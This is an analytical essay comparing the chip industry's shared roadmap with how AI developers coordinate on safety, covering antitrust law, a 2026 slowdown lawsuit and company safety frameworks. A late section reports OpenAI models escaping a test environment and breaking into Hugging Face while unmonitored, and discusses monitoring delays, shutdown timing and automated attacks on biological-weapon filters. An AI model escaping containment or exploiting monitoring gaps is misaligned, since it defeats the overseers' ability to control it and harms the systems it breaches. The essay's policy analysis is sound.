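In September 2026 chipmakers announced a plan that resembles part of the old roadmap. News reports said that TSMC, Samsung and Intel had backed ASML in replacing the industry's standard lithography mask with a larger one, but the companies' own statements describe a looser arrangement.

The reason for a new mask is the optics of ASML's newest machines, called High NA. They have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which lowers the finest half-pitch they can print in one exposure from about 10 nanometres to about 6. But their mirrors shrink the pattern eight times in one direction instead of four, so the same 6-inch mask covers only half the area on the wafer, 26 by 16.5 millimetres instead of 26 by 33. A chip larger than 429 square millimetres, as many AI processors are, no longer fits into one exposure, and the factory has to stitch it together from two.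 A mask of 6 by 12 inches would restore the full area and roughly halve the number of exposures per wafer.

ASML and TSMC announced an industry initiative on 7 September (ASML, 2026). It aims to have a pilot line for larger masks by 2031 and the complete system ready for production by 2033. The two years between those dates match the lead time that the old roadmap expected of suppliers. Samsung said in a separate statement with ASML that it would join the initiative, but gave no date for the masks. In its own statement with ASML, Intel said that it had championed the larger format for more than three years and would keep working with the industry on it. That statement gives no date, does not say that Intel has joined the TSMC initiative, and devotes more space to what customers can already do with 6-inch masks.

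| Company | High NA machines in production | Larger mask |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Already, for some layers of some processors | Supports it, no date |
| Samsung | By 2028, for DRAM | Will join the initiative, no date |
| TSMC | From 2030 | Pilot line by 2031, production by 2033 |

The three chipmakers agree on the format, but only one has set a timetable (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). Their agreement shows that private talks cannot replace everything the roadmap did, even for three giant customers, though it would be an overstatement to call it a common roadmap. A larger mask needs new blanks, new machines to write and inspect it, and new equipment to carry it around the factory. The companies that make these want to know that all their customers will switch to the larger size.

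The industry had the same problem with the 450-millimetre wafer, but this time ASML is leading the effort, and its largest customer has named a year. The statements do not specify who will pay the mask makers and other suppliers. TSMC and ASML report only that suppliers have "expressed their interest". Shilov (2026), in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML to deploy larger*, expects the change may take years even with this support. A mask maker that started rebuilding its production line now would be relying mainly on TSMC's dates.

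## What competition law allows rivals to agree

For 18 years, competing chipmakers met regularly to discuss when their next technology should arrive. In many industries, a lawyer would have advised against such discussions because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban.

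Rivals can restrain competition without fixing prices. If chipmakers had agreed to keep to a three-year node cycle, for example, their customers would have waited longer for cheaper transistors. Agreeing on quality can also do harm, because customers lose the benefit of choosing between products if none is better than the others.

US courts judge agreements between rivals in two ways. They treat price fixing, market sharing and plain agreements to cut output as illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to competition. A joint research project has a good chance of being upheld only if the court applies the rule of reason.

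### What the 1984 act gives

A plaintiff that wins an antitrust case normally collects three times its loss. In the early 1980s, American companies argued that this threat discouraged joint research, and in 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act. U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) extended the law to joint production. The amended law gives joint ventures two main protections.

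Under section 3, a court cannot treat a qualifying venture as illegal per se. It must apply the rule of reason and consider effects on competition in research as well as in products. This holds even if the venture has not told the government it exists.

Under section 4, a plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, with interest and legal costs. If a venture cost a customer $100 million five years before the judgment, the customer would collect about $128 million at 5 percent interest, rather than the $300 million it could collect without the act. To get this protection, the venture must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its members and aims within 90 days of signing its agreement. The agencies publish a short notice but do not approve the venture.

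The act does not cover exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices that the venture does not reasonably need. It also excludes dividing up a market, restricting what the partners produce or sell outside the venture and, with a narrow exception for protecting trade secrets, restricting their other research. These activities are not automatically illegal, but the ordinary rules apply to them, including triple damages.

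The act changes the test a court applies to registered consortia such as SEMATECH and how much they pay if they lose. Flamm calls this "limited antitrust immunity," but "immunity" is too strong, because plaintiffs can still sue a registered venture and win, and the government can still ask a court to stop it. Congress said the 1993 amendments were meant as clarification, since companies might have "mistakenly perceived" the antitrust laws as a barrier to cooperation that helps competition.

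### Was the roadmap covered?

Flamm writes that the national roadmap and the ITRS flourished under the act's "sheltering umbrella", but cites no notification for the roadmap. SEMATECH, a consortium with a contract and a list of members, fits the act easily, but the roadmap is a harder case. The act's definition of a joint venture includes the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information", which describes the roadmap well. But section 3 protects people who are making or performing a contract, and the roadmap's participants had not promised each other anything. Section 4 protects only conduct within the scope of a notification. SEMATECH's own work on the roadmap may well have qualified, but a Korean memory maker that answered the DRAM questionnaire probably could not have relied on SEMATECH's notification.

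The roadmap's design probably protected it more than the statute did. Participants were not bound to any date, and the survey of memory makers combined their plans into a figure without naming any company. The costs in the tables were targets for the whole industry, not any company's actual costs. Most importantly, companies remained free to beat the published dates, and they did. A customer would have struggled to show harm in a lawsuit, because the roadmap was meant to make better chips arrive on time.

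### Memory prices and exhaust gases

Between 1999 and 2002, several memory makers broke the law by coordinating the prices they charged large computer makers for DRAM. Four companies pleaded guilty in the United States.

| Company | Plea announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | 2004 | $160 million |
| Hynix | 2005 | $185 million |
| Samsung | 2005 | $300 million |
| Elpida | 2006 | $84 million |

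Micron, the American producer, cooperated with the investigation and avoided prosecution. Several executives from the other companies went to prison. The charges concerned prices, not technology. A memory maker could tell the roadmap's organisers when it expected to reach a given half-pitch, but agreeing with a competitor on what to charge Dell was a crime. The case also shows that companies which cooperate lawfully on technology may be fixing prices elsewhere.

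The German car case is closer to the AI question because it did not involve prices. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros, while Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, but cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue and so requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, the carmakers agreed at technical meetings on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured each other that none of them would clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

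The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel. But it told the companies that they had been free to standardise the filler neck of the tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and develop dosing software together. These helped the technology work, while the agreement on tank sizes removed the incentive to use it well.

### Sharing tests and incident reports

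In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examine 14 possible forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law. They argue that most of the conflict with competition law is avoidable and that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns, but they warn that uncertainty alone could deter companies from cooperating. The EU can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, and its rules apply to foreign companies with customers in the EU. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, addresses similar questions under US law.

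Sharing test methods carries little legal risk. If two frontier developers jointly work out how to measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they are doing joint research, and each still decides what to build and when to sell it. Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could fit the 1984 act's definition of a joint venture. The risk rises when developers test each other's unreleased models, because the tester learns what a competitor is about to launch. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 but used only public ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. An independent tester could examine unreleased models and pass on only the safety results, much as the roadmap's organisers handled the memory makers' plans.

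Sharing incident reports is also low-risk if the reports stay technical. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US agencies have suggested that properly structured exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". A report that a certain kind of prompt defeats a model's safeguards is similar. But if the report adds that the developer will postpone its next model until March because of the flaw, rivals learn how long they have to launch theirs first. The launch date doesn't help them fix the flaw, so a careful developer would leave it out.

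### A common minimum safeguard

The legal risk of a shared safety standard depends on whether developers remain free to exceed it. In 1999 the European Commission accepted an agreement among manufacturers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop making the least efficient ones. They could still compete to make the most efficient machine, and customers got lower electricity bills. The chipmakers' pledge on fluorinated gases also left companies free to cut more than they had promised. The German carmakers, by contrast, agreed to do no more than the law required.

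AI developers could therefore agree that every model must refuse to help with biological weapons and pass a given test before release. They would run a much greater legal risk if they agreed that nobody would go beyond that test or advertise doing so. Even a true minimum can raise antitrust problems if only the largest companies can afford to meet it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of short opinions, one antitrust specialist points to a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

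In 2004 Congress extended the 1984 act to organisations that develop standards through an open process, but not to the companies that take part in them. If AI developers wrote a common safeguard through such a body, the body could limit the damages it might owe, but the developers would still face triple damages.

### An agreement to delay a model

Agreeing to delay a model is legally the riskiest kind of cooperation, because it restricts output. In a scheme Felstead considers, a developer whose model fails a safety threshold would notify its competitors, and all of them would stop work on models of that type until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead writes that this "could be the most practical and useful safety intervention available", but that a court could readily see it as a classic restraint of trade.

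The 1984 act would not cover an agreement to postpone a release or to stop training. It excludes agreements that restrict what each company sells outside the venture, as postponing a release would, or that restrict its other research, as stopping training would.

The companies would argue that the delay made the public safer, but a US court might refuse to consider this. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. One of the Chamber's experts says this case may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Developers could argue that safer models are better products and that a delay therefore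 helps competition on quality, but they would have to explain why each could not delay its own model without an agreement.

Enforcers have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to slow down. Two chipmakers that both slowed down would have saved money, and AI developers would too, since they spend enormous sums on each new model. An enforcer cannot easily tell whether the rivals are worried about safety, their costs, or both.

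A company that delays its own model without an agreement does not break Section 1, even if it announces its reasons. But a company's own decision can be hard to distinguish from an agreement. OpenAI has long promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead notes that a promise to stop competing might count as a decision by OpenAI alone, but assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent.

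### The lawsuit of September 2026

This boundary became the subject of a lawsuit after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call, then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

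On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

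The public statements show that the companies wanted to cooperate, but not necessarily that they agreed on a pace. Their several weeks of work together could have been about test methods, which would be much easier to defend. But the complaint cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that reasoning, a company that openly asks whether a safety agreement is legal will give future plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

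### Guidance, an exemption or regulation

Developers had less official guidance by then than two years earlier. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they considered outdated. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidance, but *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a law firm's alert, noted that the agencies had not released a draft.

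The old guidelines would not have settled the hardest cases anyway. One of their "safety zones" covered joint research only if at least three comparable, independent research efforts remained outside the collaboration. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would probably not have qualified.

Congress has considered a narrow antitrust exemption. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 to protect AI companies that share information about threats. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Felstead had proposed a similar protection, modelled on a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and also suggested amending the 1984 act to allow temporary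 output restrictions tied to specific dangers. An exemption for threat information would further reduce the legal risk of sharing it, which is already the least risky kind of cooperation, but would not protect an agreement to delay.

The companies wanted more than that. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their request for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Ferguson also doubted their sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells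 companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

For tests, incident reports and minimum standards, the experts are probably right that guidance would be enough. Guidance would help much less with an agreed delay, because a business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do and does not stop consumers from suing. Only Congress could reliably block a case like the one in California. The companies could also ask the government to impose the delay. American competitors may legally lobby together for regulation, even regulation that limits competition, and a company required by law to wait does not need an agreement with its rivals.

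An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. The European Commission's guidelines on horizontal agreements (those between competitors), revised in 2023, allow joint standards if participation is open, the process is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard and everyone can get access to it on fair terms. A new chapter on sustainability gives similar protection to standards for goals such as cutting pollution, if companies remain free to exceed those standards. The standard must also either not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or involve companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. The chapter does not list AI safety among its examples, and the leading developers' combined share would exceed 20 percent.

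In the EU, companies mostly have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the treaty's conditions, though the Commission can issue informal guidance on new questions. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, therefore slightly overstates the case in saying that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. Companies should not expect much sympathy for a slowdown, since the EU's antitrust chief says competition between AI companies makes the technology less risky, according to the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

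## What AI developers have already agreed on safety

So far, AI developers have mostly cooperated in ways that carry little antitrust risk. They have promised governments that each company will write its own safety policy, which the industry calls a frontier safety framework. Each framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards it adds once a model reaches a certain level, called the capability threshold. Some developers also share information about threats. No published agreement commits them to a common definition of a dangerous model or to a shared set of dates.

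### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and the memory maker Samsung. More companies signed later, and Longterm Wiki gives a total of 20.

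Each signatory promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, but each company chose its own. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

Governments intended to fill that gap. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds.

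The best-known developers had already done the main thing they promised in Seoul, which was to publish a safety framework. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before Seoul. OpenAI's progress report ahead of the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025) pointed to a framework from December 2023. The commitments therefore mattered more for the other signatories, many of which did not publish one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment from the research group GovAI, counts Anthropic and 11 other companies with such frameworks. Even if all 12 had signed in Seoul, at least eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework about a year after it was due.

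Earlier promises had also gone unmet. In November 2023, four large developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release, but three had not yet done so by the following April, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access has since improved. Anthropic lists the British and American government institutes among its outside testers, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four independent organisations would work inside the company.

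Outsiders give the companies middling marks. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary promises to the White House. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was only 17 percent for protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model). The scores rely on public evidence, so they may understate security work that companies keep secret. The same year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, gave its best overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic. It gave no company more than a D for plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

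### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how its members test for dangerous capabilities, limit misuse and work with outside assessors.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing information about dangerous capabilities is the most sensitive part, because it also shows rivals what a coming model can do. The members do not publish what they exchange, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved.

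The Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to SEMATECH, the chipmakers' research consortium, but it does less than the roadmap committee did. The committee published one set of figures for the whole industry, while the Forum's reports describe good practice and let each member set its own thresholds. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members when the Forum's members signed the information-sharing agreement.

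### What became a legal duty

Two sets of rules have since made parts of these promises compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any major change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is very little for a company of that size.

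The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each model and disclose serious incidents. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

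Neither California's rules nor the EU's set a number for how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but a company with weak thresholds can comply by sticking to them. The EU's AI Office has more room to object to a weak framework.

The leading developers now keep their legal compliance documents separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU in May, but still bases its own decisions on its older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to other documents. This probably means that a regulator can enforce only the legal document, and that the company can freely change its more ambitious one.

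### One danger, three definitions

Biological weapons are a good test of how similar the frameworks are, because all the leading developers cover them. The table lists the main thresholds in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI was still using its framework to classify models in September 2026.

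| Developer and threshold | Whom the model would help | To do what | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "non-novel" weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Filter dangerous requests, vet users who need exemptions, search for ways around the filters, secure the model |
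| Anthropic, "novel" weapons | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Reduce the risk sufficiently before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle | Reduce the risk sufficiently during development too |
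| Google DeepMind, "Critical Capability Level" | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | Have an internal body review the case for safety before general release |

The lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are similar, since both concern people with basic training and weapons that already exist. But the companies use some words very differently, such as "critical". At OpenAI, "Critical" is the higher of two levels. Google DeepMind calls all of its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, including the one in the table, which is closer to OpenAI's "High". So a report that a model had reached a "critical" biological threshold would be much more alarming from OpenAI than from Google DeepMind.

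The meaning of "catastrophic" varies even more. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's legal document defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic generally uses the word for dangers such as threats to human existence, and its threshold for novel weapons refers to COVID-19, which caused about 7 million reported deaths.

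Even Anthropic's own documents describe the same danger differently. Its July policy refers to weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, while in October its roadmap page still referred to damage "far beyond" COVID-19. Anthropic had revised the threshold in May but apparently had not updated the roadmap page.

The companies also measure a model's help from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. In an invented example, 20 percent of participants in a trial complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 30 percent with the models of 2023 and 40 percent with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points by OpenAI's standard and 10 by Anthropic's. Neither framework specifies how many points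 would be too many.

None of the three frameworks sets a fixed pass mark. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic used to specify some of its tests in advance but stopped in 2024, partly because the best tests changed so often.

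Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk of their helping someone make a weapon is low. The tests do not show that the risk is high either, because knowing the biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. The company strengthened its safeguards as a precaution, but says its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

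METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that many developers' safety policies cover the same topics, such as the security of model weights, testing schedules and conditions for halting development. The developers have in effect agreed on which topics a policy should cover, though METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, stresses that each policy takes its own approach.

### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

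Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment, and Anthropic also stopped setting out fixed lists of safeguards for future levels of capability.

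Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. A similar problem kept chipmakers on an expensive two-year cycle. Anthropic also cited ambiguous tests and the lack of government action.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once AI can help design novel weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic had previously presented level 4 as its own future standard, but now promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. RAND describes level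 5, which would protect against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible".

Some of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If all its competitors with such models can make that case for theirs, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, it will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

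These conditions are sensible for a company that fears falling behind, but they require good information about rivals, which Anthropic admits in the policy it will often lack. Also, neither promise to delay applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards, and that the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without equivalent protections. They had never thought a pause likely. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, which could force it to stop. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the new reporting, and that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work.

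The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher and sees almost no meaningful commitments left on releasing models. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as one. This seems right about most releases, because an outside review is mandatory only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

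The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the company's thresholds. The commitments include no procedure for deciding whether a signatory has broken them.

### A safety roadmap for one company

Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular reports on the risks of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. The company describes these goals as ambitious but achievable, and not as hard commitments. The list had five goals after the update of 19 October 2026.

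| Target date | Goal |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies |
| 1 January 2027 | Build a system that investigates misuse of its products with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks |
| 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour |
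| 15 January 2027 | Publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not |
| 1 July 2027 | Complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements |

The furthest date among Anthropic's goals was less than nine months away, compared with 15 years in the chip roadmap. The company has a reason to plan over such a short period, since it thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Some of the goals are also easy to meet, including one that Anthropic could meet by explaining why it has no proposal about pace.

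The record of earlier goals is mixed but unusually open. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the company finished one of them almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that could find weaknesses in the filters that block help with biological weapons, at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to look for them. The company tested eight questions on three versions of the filters, and the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. The system needed one to two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

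Anthropic delayed another project, the first phase of a study of extremely secure research environments, from May to September because it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had put aside the physical security controls in the original description.

The goal for alignment (making sure that models behave as intended) was due on 1 October 2026, and its outcome was less clear. Anthropic reported that it had done much of the work but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than planned. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal without replacing it, which left the roadmap with no dated goal for alignment.

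The chip roadmap never showed which company had missed a date. Anthropic publishes its roadmap under its own name, records each change and usually gives a reason. But outsiders can't verify much of this, because the public version omits details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. For example, they can't check Anthropic's progress through a list of security improvements without seeing the list.

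Anthropic also attached a level of confidence to some goals, such as "moderate confidence" in the automated search for weaknesses. These levels are a little like the coloured cells in the chip roadmap, though Anthropic chose goals that it expected to reach. The closest equivalents to red cells are in its recommendations for the industry, which have no dates.

Anthropic credits the idea of public but non-binding targets in its roadmap to its own proposals for transparency laws and to what had worked in its earlier policies. It does not present the roadmap as an adaptation of the chip industry's. It hopes other developers will publish similar roadmaps that it can learn from, which would produce separate company roadmaps rather than a joint one.

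### OpenAI after the summer of 2026

On 18 August 2026, after its safeguards failed, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

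Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance. In August, OpenAI had only thought this possible. Further tests settled the question within weeks, because testers can let a model attack a computer system and see whether it gets in. They can't let a model help someone release a virus, so the evidence on biology stayed ambiguous for much longer.

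OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model's life in stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When its own staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it must also protect against large-scale misuse. 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that models now train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has gone online anyway, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

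The 35 seconds is a measurable standard that another developer could adopt or beat, but it is measured only from when someone gives the order. In August, OpenAI's monitoring was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Unless detection has become much faster, a model could act for half an hour before anyone decided whether to stop it.

Constantin reports that monitoring every token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. A rival that skips the monitoring can spend that money on training. AI developers have no shared goal for monitoring like the one chipmakers had for fluorinated gases.

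OpenAI is also working on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. Airlines and nuclear power plants already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It treats a full safety case as a long-term aim because each new level of capability can bring surprises. Anthropic similarly asks for "a strong argument" in its industry recommendations. The two companies may be converging on a form of evidence, but neither has said what would make an argument good enough for both.

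### Measured against the chip roadmap

Chipmakers could compare their plans because they shared a measure, the half-pitch. The nearest candidate for AI came from OpenAI on 30 November 2026, when its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, among other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Any developer can calculate it, but it doesn't directly show whether a model can help make a weapon. The proposal also leaves the exact threshold open.

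A single company's target dates are of little use to suppliers that serve a whole industry. A firm that builds secure data centres can see that Anthropic wants a set of security improvements by July 2027, but not which ones, or whether OpenAI and Google will want the same. The chip roadmap gave suppliers one set of dates for all their main customers.

The chip industry's suppliers also helped to write its roadmap. Organisations that build tests for AI models, such as METR, have a similar role to the makers of measuring instruments, but they mostly assess models and policies that developers have already produced. OpenAI's arrangement for outside assessors gives them better access but no part in writing a common plan. RAND expects level 5 security to need help from national security agencies, so a developer cannot set a credible date for it alone.

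Nobody has the job of making the frameworks consistent, as the roadmap committee did in the chip industry. METR can point out that two AI companies use different definitions, but it can't make either company change them. The Frontier Model Forum has many of the right members for the job, but they would have to give it the authority. In a recent policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards with or without government support.

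The chip roadmap came out on a fixed schedule, but AI companies revise their safety frameworks whenever they choose. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Frequent revisions make sense when the technology moves this fast, and Anthropic's changelogs are detailed. But without a fixed schedule, a company can change a threshold just before crossing it.

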